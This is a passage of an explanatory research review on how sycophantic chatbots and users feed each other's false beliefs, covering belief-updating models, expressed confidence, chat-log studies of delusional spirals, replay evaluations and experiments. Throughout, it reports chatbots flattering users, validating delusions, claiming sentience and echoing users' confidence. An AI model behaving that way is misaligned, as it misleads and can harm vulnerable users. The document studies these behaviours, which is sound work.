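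Suppose that the last term is 0.6 and that π starts at 10%, a level at which a naive user has no tipping point. One round of training raises π to 17%, just enough to create one. If each new version starts from the last and the ratings still favor agreement as much, π rises to 27%, then 40%, then 55%, and the tipping point falls from nearly 100% to 58%. Developers can interrupt this sequence by changing the ratings, penalizing flattery or withdrawing a version, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

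Chatbots can also come to agree with users more when nobody directly rewards agreement. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistaken beliefs.

Training on user ratings links users to each other, as in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in. If someone in a delusional spiral rates the chatbot's replies highly and developers train on those ratings, the next version becomes slightly more agreeable to a stranger who has just begun to wonder about a similar idea. But one person's ratings hardly affect a model that millions use, and this feedback is too slow to explain how one person's belief changes over a weekend.

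## How does the way a chatbot expresses uncertainty affect the loop?

Training on human ratings can change how sure a chatbot sounds as well as how often it agrees. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that such training can penalize expressions of uncertainty and so encourage overconfident answers. Overconfident wording would make no difference in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, because every reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 however the chatbot words it. A real user may be swayed more by "this is certainly right" than by "this might be right".

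### Direction, confidence and accuracy

A chatbot's reply to a user's theory has three properties that can vary separately: whether it supports or opposes the theory, how sure it sounds, and how likely it is to be correct. For example, "I'm certain your proof works" and "your proof may well work" both support the user, and a chatbot can write either one on equally poor grounds.

*Expressed confidence* is how sure a reply sounds. If q is that confidence as a probability, a simple rule for its effect is

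new log-odds = old log-odds ± trust × ln(q/(1 − q))

with a plus if the reply supports the claim and a minus if it opposes it. Trust is the evidence weight from earlier, applied to the chatbot's stated confidence. The rule makes sense if the chatbot started at even odds and has evidence the user lacks. To end at 90%, it must have had evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, and a user whose trust is 1 adds all of it.

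*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes a similar rule. In the study, 200 people repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct, given how confident the AI was. The model multiplies the log-odds of the AI's confidence by a sensitivity and adds a baseline level of trust, a term missing from the rule above. Participants learned to compensate for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but many struggled when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. People can only learn this way if they find out which answers were correct, and someone discussing a private theory with a chatbot rarely finds out.

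The table applies the rule to ten agreeing replies, for a user who starts at 50%.

| | Ten replies at 90% | Ten replies at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust of 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 58 to 1 (98.3%) |
| Trust of 0.3 | 729 to 1 (99.9%) | 3.4 to 1 (77%) |

At a trust of 1, she needs three replies at 90% confidence to pass 99%, or 12 replies at 60%. At a trust of 0.3, she needs seven replies at 90%, or 38 at 60%. A wary user therefore passes 99% sooner with a chatbot that sounds 90% sure than a trusting user does with one that sounds 60% sure.

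The chatbot's accuracy doesn't appear in the rule, but it should determine her trust. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time when it expresses 90% confidence, she should give its replies a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 9, so her trust should be 0.18. If it would have agreed with her whatever the truth was, her trust should be zero.

### Ten replies, one witness

A user who places the right amount of trust in a single reply can still become overconfident after ten, because the rule treats each reply as independent evidence. Suppose all ten rest on one fact that the chatbot found in the first round. If that fact justifies 60% confidence, she should be at 60% after the tenth reply, as she was after the first. If all ten rest on her own opening statement, she should still be at 50%. Adding them up at full trust takes her to 98.3% in both cases.

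Most real replies would fall somewhere between independence and pure repetition. For ten signals with normally distributed errors that are all equally correlated, the correct total is

total log-odds = sum of the separate log-odds ÷ (1 + 9 × correlation)

If the chatbot's replies have a correlation of 0.5, ten replies at 60% provide less evidence than two independent ones and justify only 68% confidence. At that correlation, no number of replies can provide more evidence than two independent ones.

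Lower trust delays this mistake but doesn't correct it. A user might start at even odds and hear 50 reassurances, about as many as Brooks heard, each at only 60% confidence. If she gives each one a trust of 0.3, she still ends at odds of 438 to 1. The number of replies matters so much because the rule doesn't limit how much one source can contribute in total.

Double counting would also push the same user much too far toward disbelief if a chatbot restated one sound objection ten times. But a sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with her, so most of the replies she counts repeatedly support her view.

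### Why hedging everything isn't enough

A chatbot that always agrees raises the user's confidence as long as it sounds more than 50% sure. If it sounds 51% sure and her trust in it is 1, it would take 115 replies to move her from 50% to 99%. Hedging slows the increase, but only a reply that treats her belief as less than 50% likely can lower her confidence.

Hedging every reply equally doesn't move the tipping point either, for the same reason that a change in evidence weight doesn't. In Chandra and colleagues' settings with an agreement rate of 0.5, it would stay at 60% if the chatbot expressed every reply at 53% confidence. Smaller steps do make it harder for an unlucky run of replies to carry an undecided user past that point. Her chance of a spiral falls from 31% to 21%. (The figures here are calculations from those settings, with trust at 1.)

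Which replies the chatbot hedges matters much more. The table shows the critical agreement rate, above which a false belief sustains itself in a user who is nearly certain of it.

| Confidence when agreeing | Confidence when contradicting | Critical agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 17% |
| 65% | 60% | 0 |
| 55% | 60% | 45% |
| 60% | 90% | 74% |

A chatbot that sounds slightly more confident when it agrees with the user than when it disagrees has the same effect as a confirmation bias in the user. Tact could produce this pattern, since politeness calls for softening disagreement but not agreement.

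Calibrated doubt would do better than general modesty. A source is *calibrated* if it is right 60% of the time when it expresses 60% confidence, and likewise at other levels. At an agreement rate of 0.5, the likelihood ratios worked out earlier for the informed user correspond to 53% confidence when the chatbot agrees with the user and 60% when it contradicts her. If the chatbot expressed these confidence levels, even a naive user who took them at face value would update correctly. Her tipping point would disappear, and her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood would be at most one in 99.

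But a chatbot can do this only if some part of it tracks how much evidence its agreement provides. It also can't state an honest overall probability for an unlikely theory while taking the user's side, because "This has about a 5% chance of being right" contradicts a user who believes the theory, however kindly the chatbot phrases it.

### How people read confidence

People respond to hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Ordinary replies convey less of the model's uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers with explanations from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect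 answer, the probability the model itself assigned was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the default explanations, their estimates were higher for the correct answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This could make double counting worse, because a chatbot that restates an old point at greater length may seem to have found new support for it.

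Hedging also reduces belief change less than the rule predicts. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale, read an AI message about each and rated them again. Their ratings moved toward the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged messages, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones, which used words like "undoubtedly". The hedged messages had about two-thirds of the effect of the plain ones, whereas under the rule a reply at 60% would have less than a fifth of the effect of one at 90%. The comparison is rough, since the messages contained no percentages and the ratings were not in log-odds. But it suggests that people respond to a message's content even when the wording is unsure, and that more confident wording is not always more persuasive.

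Words for uncertainty are imprecise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models assign higher probabilities to them than people typically do, with the largest gap for "possible". If the same is true in conversation, a chatbot would take a user's tentative "it's possible that I've found something" as a stronger claim than she meant, which would slightly reinforce the loop.

### Does hedging help people judge?

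Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from an AI that was right half the time. Some of these people saw no hedges, while others saw hedges on a random half of the answers. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" cut agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who never saw the AI got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm from the unreliable AI.

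These hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so they probably helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after an unhedged one. The rule for expressed confidence doesn't include this increase in searching. It may be the most useful effect for someone in a spiral, because searching brings in evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty at the level of relations within an answer made people less likely to click links or search the web.

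Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it matters which replies are hedged. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place, without seeing the board. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants who read its original messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the correct ones. When given a precise description of each piece, participants accepted 57% of the wrong placements. When the researchers also added hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the correct ones.

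The researchers could do this because they knew the answers. For another group, they placed the hedges where the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were most uncertain. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong placements and only 60% of the correct ones. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong placements, but 64% of all placements were wrong, so the model's uncertainty was hardly better than chance at finding errors, though it might do better on other tasks. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately, but their own answers to the questions did not improve.

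### Confidence that follows the user

Dohnány and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's expressions of confidence may depend more on sycophancy and on staying consistent with itself than on accuracy. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far a reply's support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief when the user offers no new evidence. They estimated probabilities from ordinary prose, whereas Atwell and colleagues asked models to state them explicitly.

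They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash write 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, with apparent attitudes from sceptical to convinced, and gave the prompts to 18 models, including those two. The same two models also judged the belief that each prompt and each reply expressed, by estimating what the writer would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. For each claim, they then fitted

log-odds in the reply = baseline + slope × log-odds in the prompt

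The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. At a score of 20, the reply's support for a claim shifts a fifth as much as the user's apparent belief in it. When users asked questions or discussed a claim, scores were low for some models and substantial for others. Every model scored higher when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted. When asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it.

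The fitted line can serve as the chatbot's half of the loop. If the user multiplies the reply's log-odds by her trust and adds the result to her own log-odds, the loop gain is trust × score/100. Her belief moves toward the falsehood when her log-odds exceed −baseline/slope. The table gives scores for four models current in August 2026. Its last two columns are calculated for a false claim that the chatbot would give a 40% chance if the user seemed neutral.

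| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction | Tipping point in conversation | Tipping point under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | none in practice | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 99.7% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 93% | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 81% | 64% |

A user could therefore pass the tipping point without becoming any surer of her theory, just by switching from asking whether it is right to asking for a press release about it. The tipping point also depends on the chatbot's own view. If GLM-5.2 gave the claim a 10% chance instead of 40%, the tipping point under instruction would rise from 64% to 96%. Softening a well-founded "almost certainly not" to "probably not" undoes much of that increase.

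These tipping points exist only if the user counts each reply as new evidence. She might instead treat the reply as a second opinion and move part of the way toward it, as people did on average with the advice about dates in Kaliuzhna and colleagues' experiment. A small rise in her belief would then fade unless the chatbot's slope exceeded 1, which is a score of 100. The highest overall score was 84, for Grok-4-1-fast under instruction, though the same model reached 104 on paranormal claims. At the measured scores, whether the loop can run away depends largely on whether the user double counts the replies.

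The scores come from single messages, so they don't show whether the slope changes over a long conversation. Their size also depends on which model writes the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, although their ranking hardly changed. Scores of 7 and 16 may therefore be closer than they look, at least for predicting what a particular user would encounter.

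### What a test would vary

None of the coupled models discussed so far varies the chatbot's expressed confidence separately from the direction and accuracy of its replies. Chandra and colleagues give every reply the same weight. In Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence passes between user and chatbot and grows, but the other settings determine it, so it can't be adjusted on its own. Dohnány and colleagues varied the personalities of their simulated users and chatbots, which may have changed how confident the chatbots sounded along with many other things.

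A direct test would keep the facts and the agreement rate fixed and change only how the chatbot sets its confidence. One chatbot could always express 60% confidence, another 90%, a third could match the user's confidence, and a fourth could express confidence in proportion to how often such replies had been correct. The updating rule used here predicts that the 60% and 90% chatbots would have the same tipping point, though users would pass it at different speeds. Only the fourth chatbot should protect a user who takes its replies at face value.

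With human participants, the experimenter would need to ask for their credence after every reply and tell some of them when a reply rests on the same source as an earlier one. If credence rose more slowly among those who were told, double counting would be part of the cause. If telling them made no difference, high trust in each reply would be a better explanation, or people might be ignoring the labels, as many seem to do with warnings about flattery.

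## Do real conversations show people and chatbots reinforcing each other?

The loops described so far assume that a user and a chatbot affect each other in particular ways. Chat logs can show whether each party's messages at least change as those assumptions require. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-way model to the logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Delusional messages from either party predicted more from the other. But the largest influence they found was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, an effect that Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out.

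### What the logs contain

The logs came from members of the Human Line Project's support group and from people referred by media contacts. The logs contain 390,447 messages, 180,921 from users and 209,526 from chatbots. Ten people mostly used GPT-4o and one mostly used GPT-5. The model was unknown for the other eight.

Mehta and colleagues had a language model read each message, along with the three before it, and mark whether the message endorsed a delusion. They use "delusion" loosely, for a belief that is impossible or extremely implausible, and they instructed the model to ignore jokes, fiction and hypotheticals. The model flagged 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots'. In a sample also labeled by three human raters, the majority agreed with 75% of the model's flags on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages. The model caught about 80% of the messages that the raters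 flagged. The raters often disagreed with each other, with agreement scores of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses the same labeling method to count 28 kinds of behavior in logs evidently from the same 19 people. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and AI sentience was a main theme for nine. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The chatbot often rephrased and extended what the user had said, then told them it was unusual and important. A user who accepted this would bring a bigger claim to the next exchange, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model the claim stays the same and only the user's confidence in it changes.

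Attachment may also play a role in these conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After either party expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it continued more than 50% longer. Affection could therefore make a spiral more likely by adding rounds, even if it doesn't make each reply more convincing. Alternatively, people who were already absorbed may have both talked longer and become more affectionate. Chandra and colleagues' simulations can't represent either possibility, because every conversation is fixed at 100 rounds.

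### Four pathways

Mehta and colleagues' model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. Influence can travel along four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to her later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Writing C for the chatbot and H for the human, with the source first,

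log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion = α_H + β_CH × z_CH + β_HH × z_HH

log-odds that the chatbot's next message does = α_C + β_HC × z_HC + β_CC × z_CC

Each α is a baseline, and each β is the strength of a pathway. Both vary from person to person. Each z is the influence that has built up along a pathway, and it changes at every turn of the speaker being predicted:

z now = e^(−λ) × (z at that speaker's last turn + u)

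For influence from the other party, u is the number of delusional messages that party has sent since the speaker's last turn. For influence from the speaker's own past, u is 1 if the speaker's last message was delusional and 0 otherwise. Influence fades at decay rate λ, with a half-life of ln 2/λ turns. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

The first two columns of figures give the latest version's estimates. The last two are calculated from them.

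| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Odds multiplied by, after one delusional message | After five turns in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 19 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 10 |

The strength of 5.68 is misleading by itself, because influence decays once before it affects any message. By the chatbot's next reply, a user's delusional message adds only 1.26 to the log-odds, and by the reply after that only 0.28. A chatbot's message starts lower, adding 0.53 to the log-odds of the user's next message, but fades more slowly. The two influences are equal when

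5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

which gives t = 2.3 turns. From the third turn on, more remains of the chatbot's influence on the user than of the user's on the chatbot.

The user-to-chatbot estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler numerical approximation, estimated the pathway's strength at 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31. That interval includes zero, although the text describes all four pathways as significant. Which direction looks stronger overall also depends on the version. In the current one, a delusional user message adds a total of 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds over all later turns, compared with 0.9 in the other direction. With the earlier figures, the totals were 0.8 and 0.9. The estimates for the other three pathways barely changed.

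To test whether influence runs both ways, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two models was 2,988, far above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with three extra parameters. This is strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but they don't help much with a typical message. Across the 180,921 user messages, the pathway raises the probability that the model gives to each observed label by about 0.8% on average, and a dataset that large can make even a small improvement highly significant.

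### The chatbot's own earlier messages

Influence builds up when new messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded. Five delusional messages in a row from the chatbot multiply the odds that its next message will be delusional by 19, and the odds that the user's next message will be by 2.5. In the earlier version, the chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.08 on the log-odds scale over all the conversations. The user's influence on herself averaged 0.39, the chatbot's influence on the user 0.38, and the user's influence on the chatbot 0.25. The chatbot's influence on itself also stayed high or low for longer than the others, with a detectable correlation between values up to 17 messages apart.

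This pathway is the largest partly because the chatbot had more delusional messages of its own to be consistent with. Per message, its total influence on itself is only about 1.3 times the user's influence on herself, but it endorsed delusions nearly twice as often. Mehta and colleagues attribute the influence to training, which rewards a model for producing text that is probable given what came before, and a sudden reversal is usually improbable.

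Suppose a user and a chatbot have both endorsed a theory ten times in a row, and the user then writes something sober. With the latest strengths and the earlier version's average baselines, the chance that the chatbot's reply endorses the theory falls from 94% to 82%. Without the chatbot's influence on itself, the chance would be 10%. This self-influence may partly explain why ChatGPT kept reassuring Brooks when he voiced doubts.

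Consistency can also cause harm without any flattery. Take Chandra and colleagues' impartial chatbot, but let half of its replies, chosen at random, repeat the position of the reply before. The other half report a fresh fact, which supports the falsehood 40% of the time. After a supportive reply, the next one is supportive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and after an opposing reply with probability 0.2. Over a long conversation, 40% of replies still support the falsehood, but they come in runs, and the naive user counts each repetition as new evidence. If she starts at 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood rises from 0.8% to 17%. (Each extra net confirmation she needs multiplies her chance of getting there by 7/8, where independent facts would multiply it by 2/3.)

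A developer measuring this chatbot's agreement rate would find π = 0. Models that include only agreement therefore miss one way a spiral can start, and they probably overestimate how quickly a chatbot would change course when its user begins to doubt. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after sending a harmful message, as well as how they respond to a simulated user with delusions.

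Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that test in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 stretches of real conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who reported psychological harm. At each user message, they gave a different model the conversation so far, including the original chatbot's replies, and had it write the next reply. In the stretches chosen to show a chatbot endorsing delusions, the original chatbots did so in 85.4% of their replies, compared with 62.3% for Grok 4.20, 36.7% for GPT-4o, 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.2% for GPT-5.4.

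A history of delusional replies evidently doesn't force a model to continue the same way. The fall from 85.4% to 36.7% is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o had written most of the original replies itself. Moore and colleagues picked these stretches because the replies were so bad, so even an identical chatbot would probably have done better on a second try. The replay also left out any stored memories and hidden instructions that shaped the original replies.

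In another test, they included more of the original conversation before each stretch. For every 100 extra messages, the rate of delusional behavior in GPT-5.4 rose by about 4 percentage points, even after they adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior. This suggests that the length of a conversation matters as well as how much delusional material it contains, but Mehta and colleagues' model has no term for length.

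### Prediction and cause

Mehta and colleagues describe their evidence in terms of *Granger causality*. One series of events Granger-causes a second if knowing the first's past improves a forecast already based on the second's own past. A falling barometer would Granger-cause rain because it improves the forecast, even though it doesn't make it rain. They acknowledge that their estimates don't prove causation. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so they looked for the next best evidence.

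The chatbot's messages might reveal beliefs that the user holds but hasn't stated. Chatbots write at length, while users often write only a few words. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues replayed, the user's message is "Of course." A labeler would be unlikely to count that as endorsing a delusion, even if the user fully believed one. The chatbot's long reply might make the shared belief explicit, and so predict the user's next delusional message without having caused it. The labels are also less accurate for users than for chatbots. When a user's past beliefs are poorly recorded, their effect on the user's later messages may be mistaken for the chatbot's influence.

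Differences between conversations could inflate the estimates for all four pathways, because the model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Suppose someone asks about recipes in one chat and discusses the chatbot's soul in another. A delusional message from either party indicates which kind of chat it is, so it predicts more delusional messages from both, even if neither affects the other. The labeling could also inflate the estimates, because the labeler saw the three preceding messages, and an obviously delusional one may have made it more likely to flag the next.

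Other simplifications could hide influence. The model treats a chatbot reply that firmly rejects the delusion the same as one on an unrelated topic, because both have a u of zero, so it can't show whether contradiction helps. It also misses influence that passes from one conversation to the next. One participant asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many new chats. The labeler would have treated the pasted words as the user's, though the chatbot had written them.

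The model also doesn't track particular ideas. A message about faster-than-light travel and one about a sentient chatbot are both just labeled delusional, so the estimates can't show who introduced an idea or who made it grander. Knowing that would be more useful evidence about cause than the timing of the labels.

The sample also limits the conclusions, because most or all of these people thought that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no logs from people who brought a strange idea to a chatbot and then lost interest in it. So the estimates may describe how a spiral proceeds, but they can't show how often such conversations become spirals. They also come mainly from conversations with GPT-4o. Dohnány and colleagues also found influence in both directions in simulated dialogues, but with a language model in the user's place.

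### Would it have happened anyway?

The rival explanation is that the person drives the delusion and the chatbot only echoes it. Historical cases support this view well. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described a patient with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing her through invisible wires. More recently, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, patients have said that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts. A radio or an imaginary machine can't agree with anyone, so a person can have a severe delusion without a partner that responds to it.

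Contradiction is also a poor treatment for delusions, as Mehta and colleagues note. If arguing with a deluded person rarely helps, a less agreeable chatbot might not have changed much. The logs would look as they do if the user's illness drove her own messages and, through them, the chatbot's.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a case with evidence that the user and the chatbot influenced each other. A 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania began using GPT-4o after about 36 hours without sleep. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had a history of depression. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left a digital version of himself for her to find. She urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy." It warned her at first that it could not replace him and that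 a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in a psychiatric hospital hours later.

She recovered with antipsychotic medication, which her outpatient psychiatrist later stopped. The delusion about her brother returned three months after she left hospital, when she was taking the stimulant again and had slept little because of air travel. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate." Pierre and colleagues say that this second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the view that the chatbot was more a coincidence than a cause. But after reading her chat logs, they conclude that the chatbot clearly helped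 her delusions form the first time.

The second episode is weaker evidence for the one-way view than it looks. It shows that sleep loss, a stimulant and stopping medication could bring the delusion back without much help. But she had already worked out the idea with a chatbot's encouragement, and reviving a delusion may take less than forming one. The first episode doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect either, because she was already sleepless and looking for her brother when she began. A neuropsychiatrist outside the case told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a case where the alternative explanation is even clearer, because drugs had brought on the man's mania. The chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions, and it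 contradicted medical advice.

Hospital records suggest that both kinds of case occur. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a search of 215,712 patients' records that found 73 patients whose notes described relevant experiences with AI. The researchers classified 28 as AI psychosis, 28 as psychotic ideas that were merely about AI, and 17 as neutral interactions. They had to judge from what clinicians happened to write down, so the even split doesn't mean that chatbots caused half of the psychotic cases. Of the 28 cases classed as AI psychosis, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That could be due to the model, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing.

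*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) takes a middle position based on the stress-vulnerability model, a long-standing theory in which psychosis develops when stress acts on an existing predisposition. The paper treats the chatbot as a new source of stress. On this view, the person's predisposition and the chatbot's influence cause the delusion together.

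Mehta and colleagues' estimates can illustrate this if we assume, for the sake of argument, that they are causal. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and uses the earlier version's average baselines, about 7% of the user's messages endorse a delusion once a long conversation settles. Removing the chatbot's influence on her lowers this only to 6%. If the baselines for both user and chatbot are one standard deviation higher, the share settles at 84%, and removing the same influence lowers it to 29%. The chatbot therefore makes little difference to one user and a very large difference to the other, even though its messages influence both with the same strength. These baselines aren't clinical measures of vulnerability, since they also reflect what people chose to discuss. But the calculation shows how a user's predisposition could be necessary for a spiral while the chatbot still accounted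 for most of it.

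## What happens to people's beliefs in controlled experiments?

Experimenters can test how a chatbot's replies affect people's beliefs by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing their beliefs afterward, which shows what chat logs can't: what people would have believed if the chatbot had replied differently. In some of these experiments, agreeable chatbots made people more certain of what they already believed, and in others, chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories. The coupled models can accommodate both results.

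### Guessing a rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their sampling model on 557 people with a version of Wason's number game. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then presented a second sequence and, after another guess and rating, a third. The correct rule was that all three numbers are even, whereas Wason's original rule was that the numbers increase, so the success rates aren't comparable with his.

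| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a preset list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot that fitted its sequences to people's guesses was a factual sycophant, because every sequence it showed also obeyed the real rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect. A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% ended up with the right rule, twice the ordinary chatbot's rate, though the difference may be due to chance. Praise alone doesn't seem to have kept people from the answer.

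Some of the differences in the table have weak statistical support. Batista and Griffiths predicted in advance that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not significant (p = 0.14). The ordinary chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The fivefold gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is statistically much clearer, but that comparison was exploratory. Their predictions about confidence held up better. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

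Dropout was also higher in the random-sequence group, where 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because repeated surprises are discouraging. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because even if that 16% had all failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would fall only to about 25%, four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

Random sequences helped more than sequences chosen to prove people wrong, possibly because they rule out more hypotheses. Batista and Griffiths' example of a disconfirming sequence is 2-8-14, which refutes "goes up by 2" but still goes up. Three different numbers in random order go up only one time in six, so random sequences would usually also refute any rule that requires the numbers to increase.

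Participants were much more cautious than the model's user. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by twos" and the chatbot shows 8-10-12. Among even numbers up to 98, 47 sequences fit that guess, while 117,649 fit the real rule. A random draw from the real rule would fit her guess about once in 2,500 tries, so a user who took the sequence for a random draw should multiply the odds of her guess, compared with the real rule, by about 2,500. Participants saw two such sequences and gained 9.5 points. They may have had little room to rise, since the random-sequence group must have started at an average of 57 or higher to fall as far as it did. Or they may have realized that the chatbot was picking examples to suit them.

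The ratings also differ from a credence in Chandra and colleagues' sense, because each one refers to whatever rule the participant favored at the time. A participant who was confident in "goes up by twos" and then tentatively switched to "all even" would count as losing confidence, even though the new rule is closer to the truth.

### Politics and quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on opinions that people already held. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate their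 view, another's had instructions to question it, and a third's had no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views, and people who talked to the questioning ones became less extreme and less certain. The participants included similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the same instruction pushed people with opposite views in opposite directions, as a sycophantic chatbot would. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

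In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two things a sycophantic chatbot usually does at once. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. This result favors models like Chandra and colleagues', in which users change their minds because of the evidence they receive. Like affection in the chat logs, validation could still contribute to a spiral by prolonging the conversation.

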